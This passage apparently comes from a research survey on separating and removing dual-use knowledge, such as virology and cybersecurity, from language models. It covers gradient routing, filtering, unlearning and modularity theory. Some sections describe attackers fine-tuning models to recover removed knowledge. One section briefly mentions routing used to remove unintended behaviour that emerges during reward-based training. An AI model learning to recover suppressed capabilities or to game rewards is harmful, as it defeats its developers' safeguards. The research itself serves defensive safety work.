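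Roland's group varied how often the general weights were frozen in a small model and found that less frequent freezing improved the model but weakened the separation. They scored models by a compute ratio, on which 1 means as good as an ordinary model trained on everything. When the general weights never learned from the special subjects, the model scored 0.90 on general text and 0.69 on removed subjects. These scores rose to 0.97 and 0.89 when the general weights always learned from the special subjects. Keeping knowledge of those subjects out of the general weights made the model worse at general text because that knowledge was useful there too.

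#### How to read a compute ratio

A model's compute ratio is the fraction of its training that an ordinary model had completed when it reached the same loss. Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps and its virology loss falls to 2.5 at step 6,000. Another model with a virology loss of 2.5 then has a compute ratio of 0.6.

A model can have a low ratio and still predict the subject fairly well, because loss falls quickly at first and slowly later on. If loss is proportional to the number of training steps raised to the power −0.1 (an exponent chosen for illustration), then at 60% of training it is only about 5% above its final value, so a ratio of 0.6 does not mean that 40% of the knowledge has gone.

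#### Children's stories

The first experiment used two million children's stories on 48 topics and a model with 26 million weights. Four of the topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, each had a module. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with five other methods. Data filtering trained a separate model for each combination of topics. LoRA, which trains small added matrices while the original weights stay frozen, added one topic at a time to a model trained only on general stories. Full fine-tuning retrained all the weights in a separate copy of that model for each topic. MaxEnt, a post-hoc method, trained a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about forget data. The fifth method was the DEMix design. To test whether removal lasted, the researchers retrained each model on 128 stories from each removed topic.

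| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Filtered models scored 0.78 on topics left out of their training data, because they could learn most of what they needed to predict those stories from other children's stories. GRAM nearly matched filtering on every measure, with one model instead of five. MaxEnt removed less, and retraining restored nearly all of what it had removed. DEMix did badly on everything because each expert had to learn basic English from its own small share of the stories.

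In one story, a boy named Samuel hears a whirring noise outside his house before dawn. The model had him meet a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, but find tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. The story was still coherent without the module.

#### Real dual-use subjects

The second experiment was closer to the real problem. It used a model with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each subject made up about 0.25% of the training text.

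GRAM and LoRA roughly matched filtering on general text, retained subjects and removed subjects. They also resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect. Turning a module up gradually restored performance on its subject gradually and left performance on general text unchanged.

LoRA succeeds without gradient routing. It keeps dangerous text away from the general weights by training on it later. In a separate test on smaller models, Roland's group swapped the two kinds of module and found that the training procedure affected the results much more than the module's shape did. When labels are accurate, limiting how much the general weights learn from dangerous text seems to be what matters, and gradient routing is not the only way to do that.

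#### Missing labels and combined modules

GRAM did better than LoRA in two other tests. In the first, the researchers trained models with 400 million weights after removing half of the labels. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general, while GRAM let every module help predict it and learn from it. With all the modules off, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Its general performance was slightly lower, with a ratio of 0.96 against 0.99 for filtering.

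This is the strongest evidence that absorption could be useful in practice, but half the labels were missing at random, and a real classifier makes systematic mistakes. If it missed every paper on one laboratory technique, training on the labelled text might never build the features needed to absorb that technique. Roland and colleagues list such errors among their open questions.

The other test switched on several modules at once. GRAM's virology score stayed the same when the other three modules were also on, even though the model had never trained with all of them on. Combining LoRA modules made every score worse. If four modules combine freely, one training run gives 16 versions of a model, while filtering would need 16 runs.

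#### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with more data for the larger ones. GRAM and LoRA gave results close to filtering's at every size. As the models grew, their compute ratio on removed subjects fell, while their performance in general and on virology, the one subject they kept, stayed close to an ordinary model's. The researchers suggest that small models improve on virology mainly by learning how language works, which they can learn from any text, while larger models already know this and gain more from the virology itself, so they lose more when it is missing.

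This trend calls for caution because the ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size, and larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. For example, a small model with a ratio of 0.7 might have a virology loss of 3.0, and a large one with a ratio of 0.4 might have a loss of 2.6. The larger model falls further short of an ordinary model of its size, but it is still better at virology than the small one, and the risk of misuse depends on absolute ability.

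The models also became harder to retrain as they grew, but this is partly an effect of the test, which always gave the imagined attacker about half a million tokens of text on each subject. That is about a fifth of the virology text the smallest model would have trained on, but only about 0.2% of what the largest would have. An attacker with more text could recover more, and the same would be true of a filtered model.

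#### What remains untested

All of these results use loss as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities, and all come from models trained only to predict text. Developers then train such models to follow instructions and refuse some requests, and nobody has yet worked out how to do this with GRAM or whether it would preserve the separation. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

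Routing also cannot isolate knowledge that the rest of the training text teaches. Suppose that virology examples in the previous section's four-subject network could change only virology's own pathway. The other three subjects would still train the shared pathway to do everything that virology needs. Deleting virology's own pathway would therefore lower the network's virology output only from 1 to 0.998. Data filtering would fail for the same reason. Real virology includes facts that other subjects do not teach, which is why the experiments worked, but routing and filtering can remove only those facts.

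### Sorting the contents of a single example

Labels for whole documents are crude, because a document about a dangerous subject also teaches harmless things. *Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two within each example, using models that generate images from written descriptions. A photograph of a rifle on sand shows a weapon, but also how light falls on dark metal. A language model splits the photograph's description into "An assault rifle", which goes to a removable branch of the image model, and "A dark object resting on sand", which goes to a shared branch.

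The main test treated images of dogs as safe and the other 869 classes of objects as unsafe. After the researchers removed the unsafe branch, a separate classifier recognised the requested kind of dog in 91% of the model's images, compared with 79% for a model trained only on dogs and 83% for one trained on everything. The unsafe pictures had therefore taught the model something useful about drawing dogs. When the researchers requested an unsafe object, the classifier almost never recognised it in the model's images, compared with 56% of the time for the model trained on everything. With a different architecture, all three models drew dogs about equally well, but removing the branch again stopped the unsafe objects from appearing. The method requires describing the harmless part separately, which is easier for an image of a rifle on sand than for a paper on how a virus enters cells.

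Routing can also separate behaviours. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent in a simple grid to reach one kind of square and avoid another. They could check which kind it had reached in only a few episodes. They sent the learning from each kind to a different module, then used only the module for the wanted squares. With checks on 5% of the squares, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many checks. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a similar approach for language models that learn from rewards. When the training program detects unintended behaviour, it blocks the update to the part of the model that the developer will keep and doubles the update to the part they will remove.

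### The need to name dangers in advance

A developer who uses routing has to decide what is dangerous before training begins. If a new danger is discovered afterwards, the model has no module for it, and making one would mean training again. Sundara Rajan and colleagues intend their method for concepts known in advance and say that those identified later will still need post-hoc unlearning.

One reply is that labelling data by broad subject is enough. Developers already know they are worried about virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and a virology module could absorb a dangerous technique that nobody had thought to label. This works only if the new danger falls within a subject that already has a module. It also makes removal less precise, since deleting the virology module would remove harmless knowledge of virology too.

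Another reply is to make every document removable. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, object that gradient routing needs a separate set of neurons for each subject, which would be impractical for millions of documents. They trained a model with a billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles and gave each article its own set of removable neurons. Every layer has 500 shared neurons, which always run, and a pool of 8,000 others. An article's title determines which 100 neurons from the pool run when the model reads that article. Two articles have only about one of these neurons in common on average, so the model can keep them largely separate without a huge number of neurons.

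A fact that appears in only one article tends to settle in that article's neurons, even without gradient masks, because other articles seldom disturb those neurons. A fact that appears in many articles settles in the shared neurons. When Ghosal's team switched off an article's neurons, the model lost most of the facts found only in that article but kept those that also appeared elsewhere, much like a model retrained without the article. Two post-hoc methods damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate. The team also removed the Harry Potter books, and the removal withstood retraining that reversed post-hoc unlearning in fewer than ten steps.

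Giving each article its own removable neurons lets a developer remove a document, such as an article whose publisher wants it withdrawn, without choosing it in advance, but this does not work for capabilities. Thousands of articles teach virology, so most of that knowledge should end up in the shared neurons and would remain after the neurons for individual articles were switched off. The developer could avoid this by assigning all the virology articles to the same removable neurons, but would then have to name the subject in advance.

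*Learn to be Unlearned* proposes choosing the divisions automatically. A program sorts the training text into groups by meaning, without labels, and a small router selects which block of the model's weights should learn most from each group. To remove something later, the developer applies an existing unlearning method only to the relevant block. On two standard tests, this harmed the rest of the model less than unlearning without the blocks, but it did not make the model forget more thoroughly. Since the last step is still post-hoc unlearning, the knowledge may only be suppressed.

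Even if a developer identifies a dangerous capability correctly and removes it completely, it could return when someone supplies the missing knowledge in a prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this, as filtered models were in the *Deep Ignorance* study. In an online discussion of the work by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, a reader asked whether removal would still be useful once models can work out the missing knowledge for themselves. The reply was that an attacker would have to supply a great deal of virology, which takes more computation and gives the developer a chance to notice. That defence works only while the developer runs the model, because nobody monitors the prompts when others run it from public weights.

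## Does ordinary training vary its goals or reward adaptability?

Developers would not need to force capabilities to separate if ordinary training already supplied the conditions that produce modules in the evolutionary simulations. Two of those conditions are goals that vary but keep the same sub-problems, and selection for the capacity to adapt. In language-model training, the text changes with every batch, and most models go through several stages. But the batches may change too fast, and the stages may be too few, to have the same effect.

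### Shuffled text as a single goal

In the matrix model, Kashtan and colleagues showed that switching goals very quickly is equivalent to keeping the average of those goals as a single constant goal. Training on shuffled text is close to this limit. Suppose virology makes up 0.25% of the documents and each batch contains 4,000 documents. A batch then has ten virology documents on average, and only about one batch in 22,000 has none. Nearly every step therefore trains on virology and everything else together, so the goal hardly switches.

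Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, describe what shuffled batches do in general. With vanishingly small steps, training follows the path it would take on the whole dataset at once. With small but finite steps, the average run follows a slightly different loss:

C + (η/4m) · (‖g₁‖² + … + ‖gₘ‖²)

Here C is the loss on the whole dataset, η is the learning rate, m is the number of batches in one pass through the data, and g₁ to gₘ are the batch gradients. When a network fits all its data perfectly, every gradient is zero, so the extra term doesn't favour a modular perfect fit over a tangled one.

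Language models never predict text perfectly, so the extra term may still affect them. According to *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023), the term partly pushes the gradients of different batches to align. A step on batch 1 changes the loss on batch 2 by about −η g₁·g₂, where η is the learning rate and g₁ and g₂ are the two batches' gradients. If two subjects use separate weights, this product is zero and training on one doesn't affect the other. If they share weights and need similar changes, the product is positive and training on one helps the other. The term therefore discourages interference, but it favours useful sharing over separation. This analysis may also describe real training poorly, because it assumes that the learning rate times the number of batches is small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation.

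Averaging the goals worked in the matrix model because one matrix could satisfy both at once, but Kashtan and colleagues point out that non-linear systems generally can't. When only the left half of the retina contains an object, the right answer is "no" under one goal and "yes" under the other, so a network trained on a shuffled mixture could only learn to give an answer halfway between the two. Language models seldom face such contradictions, because the task is usually clear from the text. A single function can answer questions about viruses and also write poems, and in terms of the biological theory, that function is one very large constant goal.

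### When a mixture of tasks determines the parts

A constant goal can still produce separate parts if only a separated solution fits all the data. In *Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) worked out when this happens in a simplified setting. A "teacher" network had several sets of weights, or modules, and blended a few of them for each task. A "student" network of the same design was trained on each task's inputs and outputs, without information about which modules the teacher had used.

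They proved that a student that fits the training tasks perfectly can also solve every other blend of the modules, provided that every module appears in at least one task and the tasks link all the modules together. Suppose there are six modules and the training tasks combine 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 5 with 6. The student has seen every module but will probably fail on a task that combines 1 with 6, because it may have arranged its hidden units differently for modules 1 to 3 than for modules 4 to 6. Adding tasks that combine 3 with 4 solves the problem. The number of tasks needed grows linearly with the number of modules, even though the number of possible combinations grows exponentially.

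This gives some support to the idea that varied data reveal the parts of a problem, but it helps less with removing one. The theorem guarantees only that the student's modules are linear combinations of the teacher's. If the teacher had one module for virology and another for medicine, the student could store their sum in one module and their difference in the other. It could still handle both subjects by combining the modules in the right proportions, but deleting either module would damage both. To remove virology, a developer would first have to find the combination that corresponds to it.

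The theorem also requires the student to be no larger than the teacher. In experiments, some extra size helped training. But when the tasks used discrete combinations of modules, the student matched the teacher less well once it had more than about eight times as many hidden units or twice as many modules as the teacher. Changing the weight decay did not fix this. Extra size did not cause this problem when the tasks blended modules in continuously varying proportions.

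A language model has to be large enough for all its training text, so it probably has far more units than any one capability needs. Even without spare units, a network with a middle layer can mix capabilities in infinitely many ways and still give the same outputs, as in the two-matrix model of Friedlander and colleagues. Training on mixed data therefore does not generally force a large network to separate its capabilities. Schug and colleagues also could not guarantee that gradient descent would find a modular solution, even where it was the best one.

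### Varying the goals on purpose

The AI safety researchers who failed to replicate the retina experiment also proposed a version for gradient descent. A network sees two handwritten digits side by side, x and y, and has to output ax + by. The multipliers a and b change from time to time and are not given as inputs, so the network can learn about them only from its errors. With enough possible multipliers, the same goal never has to repeat. Recognising the digits remains useful when the goal changes, and only the last step has to change.

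A reader of the proposal tried a small version of it. Some networks learned to compute x + y from two digits, x and y, for all 100 epochs (passes through the data). Others learned ax + by, with a and b redrawn every ten epochs from the non-zero whole numbers between −8 and 8, except in the last ten epochs, when the goal was x + y. The experimenter then kept one digit fixed, swapped the other, and measured how much the network's internal activity changed relative to its overall size. The change averaged about 0.68 with the constant goal and 0.55 with varying goals, over about four runs of each. In one or two further runs with varying goals, the network learned nothing useful.

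A drop of about a fifth suggests that varying the goals had some effect, but not that it produced modules. The experimenter was unhappy with the measure, which can't always distinguish units that respond to one digit from units that respond to both. Suppose one unit responds only to the left digit, with activity l, and another only to the right digit, with activity r. If their activities were instead (l + r)/√2 and (l − r)/√2, each unit would respond to both digits, but the measure would be the same. The experiment also lacked a comparison with goals that changed in unrelated ways, and the two digits arrived through separate halves of the image.

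Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, ran a more informative test. Their network had to imitate two fixed matrices, which alternated in blocks. It had two weight matrices of its own, W₁ and W₂, each multiplied by an adjustable number called a gate:

y = c₁W₁x + c₂W₂x

Gradient descent adjusted both the weights and the gates. The network received no signal about which task was current or when the task switched. The gates changed faster than the weights, and a penalty kept the gates positive and their total near 1.

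In the early blocks, both weight matrices changed to suit the current task. After several switches, each matrix came to match one task, and the network adapted by changing its gates. It also quickly learned new tasks that were sums of familiar ones. Without the faster gates and the penalty, both matrices kept overwriting what they had learned from the previous task.

The fast gates protect what the weights have learned. Let S be the specialisation of the weights, which is 1 when each matrix matches a different task, and let G be the difference between the two gates. For a fully specialised network that is switching tasks, Sandbrink's group derived

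S = √[1 − ½(τ_c/τ_w)(1 − G²)]

where τ_c and τ_w are the timescales on which the gates and weights learn. In one simulation these were 0.03 and 1.3. Halfway through a switch, when both gates are equally open and G is 0, specialisation has fallen only to 0.994. If the gates learned as slowly as the weights, it would fall to 0.71.

For the same total training time, longer blocks produced more specialisation, so ordinary shuffled training looks like a poor way to separate tasks. Sandbrink's group got the same kind of separation in a two-layer linear network without built-in gates, but again only when the second layer learned faster and had a suitable penalty. They also extended the method to a small image classifier that switched between two ways of labelling digits, but they describe this as a limited proof of concept.

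Some language models have gates, which send each token to a few of many "expert" groups of units. But Sandbrink and colleagues and Schug and colleagues both cite earlier work in which networks with modular designs did not work in a modular way. For example, some spread each task over many experts, and others used only a few of their experts.

Other recent experiments are weaker evidence on whether varied goals create modules. *Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi et al., 2024) trained networks on increasingly long parity problems, adding a new module for each length and freezing it before adding the next. These networks learned longer problems than ordinary ones of similar size, but their modules were built in. Each module also took input from the one before, so damage to early connections accumulated in later modules. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural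 Modules* (2025) obtained separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement in networks trained by reinforcement learning, but did so by raising a penalty on connections.

### Training stages as slow switching

Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict a large mixture of text, fine-tuning trains it on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn higher scores on chosen tasks. These stages last long enough to count as slow switching, but there are few of them and earlier goals rarely return in full. *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (2025) contrasts animals, which keep learning as their surroundings change, with most models, which learn from one huge body of data and change comparatively little afterwards.

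If the goals switch only a few times, training has little opportunity to form modules. A long final stage might even destroy them, since modularity in the matrix model fades once the goals stop varying. Kashtan and colleagues cite similar evidence from biology. For example, proteins whose function has stayed nearly constant throughout evolution, such as those in ribosomes, typically have less modular structures than proteins that repeatedly take on new functions.

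Weight decay alone would probably act too slowly to cause such a loss during fine-tuning. In the matrix model, only the penalty on large weights drives the fading. With the settings Wybitul's group used, weights shrink by about 0.006% per step. At that rate, a difference between two weights that nothing else maintained would take about 11,500 steps to halve, and a fine-tuning stage of 1,000 steps would reduce it by only 6%. But training on the fine-tuning data could mix capabilities much faster because it changes the weights directly. Researchers could look for this by saving copies of a model throughout a narrow final stage and removing the same capability from each. If modularity fades, removal should do more damage to the retained capabilities in later copies, at the same level of forgetting.

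Repeated switching can also make a network less adaptable: over a long series of tasks, it may gradually lose the ability to learn new ones, a problem known as loss of plasticity. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found that this depends heavily on how abruptly the tasks change. Networks kept their ability to learn for longer when transitions were gradual, which the paper achieved by blending the old and new inputs or labels, or by slowly raising the share of examples from the new task. Their explanation is that a sudden change can leave the weights stuck in a poor solution to the new task, while a gradual one lets them follow a good solution as it moves.

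The opposite happened in Parter and colleagues' evolutionary simulations, where changing goals made circuits better at adapting. But Liu and Mou's tasks, such as learning new random labels for the same images, share few useful sub-problems. Their results show that change alone is not enough to make a trained network adaptable, though changing between goals that share sub-problems might still work under gradient descent.

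### Rewarding fast adaptation

Plain gradient descent doesn't reward a network for being easy to change later. Each step depends on the current loss and its slope. If a modular network and a tangled one give identical outputs, they have identical losses, even if the modular one would adapt far more easily to the next task. Training on long documents does reward a language model for adjusting to earlier text, but this adjustment happens in the model's activations and leaves its weights unchanged.

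*A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a model's structure matters only once something changes. Rain causes people to open umbrellas. One model could store how often it rains and how likely people are to open umbrellas in each kind of weather. Another could store how often umbrellas are open and how likely rain is when they are open or closed. Both can fit the same records equally well. But if the climate becomes wetter, the first model needs to change only its rain frequency, while the second has to change both its umbrella frequency and its rain probabilities.

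If each variable has N possible values, a change in the cause requires the correct model to relearn N − 1 numbers and the other model to relearn N² − 1. For N = 10, that is 9 versus 99. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the correct model typically adapted faster, with the clearest advantage in the first 10 to 20 examples. With enough new data, the two models performed equally well again, so comparing only their final performance would not have distinguished them.

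Bengio's group turned this difference into a training objective with two loops. In the inner loop, both models adapt to a few examples from the changed data. The outer loop adjusts p, the probability that the first model has the right structure, to minimise

R = −log[pL₁ + (1 − p)L₂]

where L₁ and L₂ are the probabilities that the two models gave to the new examples as they adapted. If the first model predicted them better, minimising R raises p. This avoids the delay that makes selection for evolvability weak in nature, because every round of training includes a change and rewards the model that handled it better.

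However, fast adaptation does not always indicate the right structure. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol and Bengio, 2020) found that the correct model had a large advantage when the cause changed, but the wrong model sometimes adapted faster when the effect changed. An objective that rewards speed may therefore favour different structures depending on which changes it includes.

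#### Meta-learning in ordinary networks

Meta-learning applies the same idea to a network's weights. One common method, MAML, briefly trains a copy of the network on a task, tests it on more examples of that task, and adjusts the starting weights so that the next copy will do better. Schug and colleagues compared hypernetworks, which generate another network's weights by blending modules, with MAML and a related method, ANIL, which adapts only the last layer. Training rewarded all three for adapting well.

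On artificial tasks with a known set of modules, the hypernetworks could solve combinations that were absent from training, as long as each module had appeared in some other combination. MAML and ANIL could not. Hypernetworks also did better in two simulated grid worlds, including one where an agent had to find a particular object in a maze and perform a particular action on it. *Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (2025) reports a system that recovered the true components of its tasks, but it too had modules built in, along with a second network to choose between them.

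Rewarding adaptability therefore seems to work best when the architecture already has modules. But these experiments did not test removal, and a network that cannot recombine two skills might still store them separately.

#### Selection by developers

Developers might reward adaptability without meaning to. They try many architectures and training runs and have reason to prefer models that respond well to fine-tuning. If modular models are easier to fine-tune, this preference could make models more modular over time, much as adaptable species may outlast others.

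This effect may be weak. A new model often starts from random weights, so it inherits its predecessor's design and training method but not the modules that formed inside it. Picking the best of 100 runs also provides less than seven bits of information, whereas gradient descent adjusts billions of weights at every step. A model may also be easy to fine-tune because it has broadly useful shared features, which would make its capabilities harder to separate. Ease of fine-tuning could also make removal less durable, because an attacker could more easily fine-tune the model to recover a lost capability.

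### An experiment to settle the question

A decisive experiment would train small language models on tasks that combine the same few sub-problems in many ways, with all the sub-problems expressed in the same vocabulary. The shared vocabulary would avoid the separate inputs that made the retina and digit tasks easier. Each group of models would receive the same amount of training and weight decay.

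| Training | What it tests |
|---|---|
| All tasks shuffled together | Ordinary training, as the baseline |
| Long blocks, each with a new combination of the same sub-problems | Whether modularly varying goals produce separation |
| Long blocks of unrelated tasks | Whether change alone has the same effect |
| Shuffled tasks, with an outer loop that rewards fast adaptation | Whether selection for adaptability produces separation |

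The researchers would then remove one sub-problem from each model, compare how much performance the models lose on the remaining sub-problems at equal forgetting, and run a relearning test. If training on new combinations of the same sub-problems gave cleaner removal than both shuffled training and training on unrelated blocks, modularly varying goals would work under gradient descent. If the outer loop beat ordinary shuffled training, rewarding adaptability would work without slow switching. Repeating the experiment with larger models would show whether either benefit survives when a network has many spare units. Adding a long final stage of training on a single task would show whether the benefit lasts.

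## Does ordinary training put a price on connections?

Developers train most language models with weight decay, which penalises the size of connections. In the retina experiments of Clune, Mouret and Lipson, a penalty on the number of connections favoured modules. Because weight decay penalises size instead, it can have the opposite effect.

### Three penalties on the same two matrices

In the solvable model of 2009, the identity matrix and the matrix with ½ in every entry both map (1, 1) to itself, but only the identity keeps the two channels separate. The choice of penalty determines which matrix is penalized less.

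| Penalty | ½ in every entry | Identity | Cheaper matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights (weight decay) | 1 | 2 | ½ in every entry |
| Sum of absolute weights (L1) | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| Number of connections | 4 | 2 | Identity |

Only a penalty on the number of connections favours the identity, and even that would not reliably keep the two channels separate. Each output needs one connection, which can come from either input because both inputs equal 1. Of the four possible solutions with two connections, two keep the channels separate: the identity and its mirror image, in which each output uses the other's input. In the remaining two, both outputs depend on the same input, so removing that input breaks both. A penalty on the number of connections therefore makes a network sparse, but the data have to rule out the sparse solutions in which outputs share an input.

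Adding a middle layer doesn't make weight decay favor separation. A network that copies two inputs, l and r, can store each in its own hidden unit or store (l + r)/√2 and (l − r)/√2, and the squared weights add up to 4 either way. Qian and colleagues point out that this kind of mixing never increases a squared-weight penalty, and the networks they trained with the penalty stayed densely connected and mixed. They also show that constant noise has the same effect on training as this penalty, which explains why it produced no modules in their experiments.

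### Whether gradient steps add or multiply

Training might still make networks sparse without any penalty. In the simulations of Friedlander and colleagues, mutations that multiplied weights left few connections, while mutations that added to them did not. Gradient descent also adds a small number to each weight at each step, but in a network with several layers it changes weak pathways slowly, much as multiplication changes small weights slowly. This happens because the strength of a pathway is the product of its weights, and the gradient for each weight is proportional to the product of the others.

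Suppose an output should equal 1 and is computed from two inputs with values 2 and 1, through pathways of strength x and y. Training stops when 2x + y = 1. If each strength is a single weight that starts near zero, gradient descent raises x twice as fast as y and ends near (0.4, 0.2). Now let each strength be the product of two equal weights, so that the logarithm of x rises twice as fast as the logarithm of y. If both strengths start at 0.0001, training ends near (0.496, 0.007), and almost all of the output comes through the first pathway. If both start at 0.1, training ends at (0.4, 0.2) again, so this concentration depends on small starting strengths.

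The pathway that reduces the error fastest becomes dominant. In the four-subject network described earlier, all the subjects shared that pathway, so small starting weights can make a network both sparser and more entangled.

The result also depends on the training algorithm. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant of it, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. All the weights then move at similar speeds, and in this example both strengths would end at about ⅓. Ordinary training therefore seems unlikely to get much sparseness from multiplication, and any sparseness it does get won't necessarily separate anything.

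### Charging for length

In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) explicitly penalized connections during training. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every unit a position in space and penalizes each connection by its length times the absolute value of its weight. Gradient descent tended to get stuck with some long connections in place, so they also occasionally swapped the positions of two units if this shortened the wiring.

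One of their networks had to calculate two formulas that used different inputs. It split into two parallel parts, and its error was about 28% higher than with ordinary training. On two other sets of formulas, the error was roughly eight and eleven times as high, though still small. Accuracy at recognising handwritten digits fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%. An L1 penalty without the distances made a network sparse but not modular.

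Visible modules sometimes worked together on a single capability. A network trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59 developed three distinct modules that all contributed to the same answer. Deleting any one of them cut the network's accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%.

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* used a similar penalty to train agents to move around small grids. The penalty is the logarithm of 1 plus the weight, scaled by distance, so one large weight adds less than two weights half its size. Without the distances, the penalty is 1.62 for the matrix of halves and 1.39 for the identity, so it favours the sparse solution, whereas L1 penalises both equally.

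By the point where modules appeared, the agents' success rate had fallen by 11.4% and 12.5% in two tasks with moving obstacles, and by 0.8% in a task where they had to reach the right one of two keys. Training took 17% longer. In a three-dimensional grid, disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. In the key task, both navigation modules kept using the information about which key was the target, however large the penalty on connections was. The agent needed that information to move in either direction, and a penalty on connections can't separate what two functions both need.

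### Charging for activity

Qian and colleagues did get modules with noise that grew with each unit's activity. They derived a non-random penalty that has much the same effect. It multiplies each unit's squared activity by its squared outgoing weights and adds up the results. Carrying irrelevant signals therefore increases the penalty, even if later layers cancel them. Stronger noise gave clearer modules but larger errors.

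The method also needs a lot of data. The number of examples required before modules appeared grew exponentially with the number of independent functions in the task. According to the researchers, this is because a network can learn that an input is irrelevant only from examples that lie close together in every direction. As an illustration, if each extra function tripled the number of examples required, going from 4 functions to 20 would multiply it by about 43 million. Language has far more structure than randomly generated functions, so the requirement might be less severe there, but modules that appear with four functions may not appear with thousands.

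#### When separate neurons use less energy

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* that penalising activity in a simple linear network favours using separate neurons for different quantities, if activity cannot be negative and the quantities vary independently. For networks that receive only mixtures of those quantities, a later correction added assumptions, including that the sum of the squared read-out weights is fixed. When the researchers trained networks and left out either the non-negativity constraint, the activity penalty or the weight penalty, individual neurons mixed the quantities. A penalty that only encouraged sparse activity did not separate the quantities.

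Dorrell and colleagues then found the exact condition, for any set of data, under which separate neurons are more efficient than mixed ones. A neuron that can't go below zero needs a baseline high enough to cover the lowest value it has to represent. Suppose two uncorrelated quantities each average zero and range from −1 to 1. Two separate neurons need baselines of 1 each, and their squares add up to 2. If both quantities can reach −1 together, a single neuron that represents their sum needs a baseline of 2, whose square is 4, so separate neurons are more efficient. But if the sum never falls below −1, a baseline of 1 is enough, and the mixed neuron is more efficient.

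Separation therefore depends much more on whether extreme values of the quantities occur in all combinations than on whether the quantities are statistically independent. The strength of the weight penalty does not affect this condition. In one example, removing a single data point changed the best solution from separate neurons to mixed ones. In networks with non-linear units, removing the extreme combinations also mixed the neurons much more than removing a similar amount of data from elsewhere.

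Subjects that sit inside other subjects fail this condition. Suppose 20% of texts involve biology and 5% involve virology, and every virology text is also a biology text. One neuron for biology and one for virology, each with an activity of 1 when its subject is present, have a total average squared activity of 0.25. A virology neuron and a neuron for all other biology carry the same information with a total of 0.20. In the theory's terms, the second neuron is mixed because it responds to biology only when virology is absent. This arrangement might still suit a developer, since silencing the virology neuron would leave the other one working. Failing the condition therefore does not always make removal harder.

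Ordinary language models have the weight penalty but usually lack the other two ingredients. Their training loss doesn't penalize activity, and the signals that pass between layers can be negative.

#### Limiting the number of active units

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) imposed a hard limit on activity in a small model trained on children's stories. Only the 8 most active of the 8,192 feed-forward units in each layer could pass on a signal. To test whether the units had clear roles, they had a language model describe what made a unit respond, then use that description to predict whether the unit would respond to new text. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for units in an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

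That ordinary model had only 1,024 units per layer, so the model with the limit needed eight times as many. Tightening the limit from 64 active units to 8 required layers only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. When the team trained an ordinary layer to imitate a sparse one, each of its units combined about 150 sparse units. A unit with one clear role should be easier to find and delete, but the model may still need it for harmless text.

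### Limiting the number of weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, came closest to penalizing the number of connections itself. They trained models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept until, in the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 was nonzero.

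For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, the team searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary model with the same loss. Freezing everything outside a circuit at its average activity preserved performance, while freezing the circuit ruined performance.

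This is good evidence that the tasks are localized, but weaker evidence that they are separate. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit had 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task used only 9 of them. The other 32 may serve other tasks, so deleting the components could harm those tasks. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that concepts in their circuits are often still spread over units that also do other work, especially for more complex tasks, though less so than in ordinary models. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained individually.

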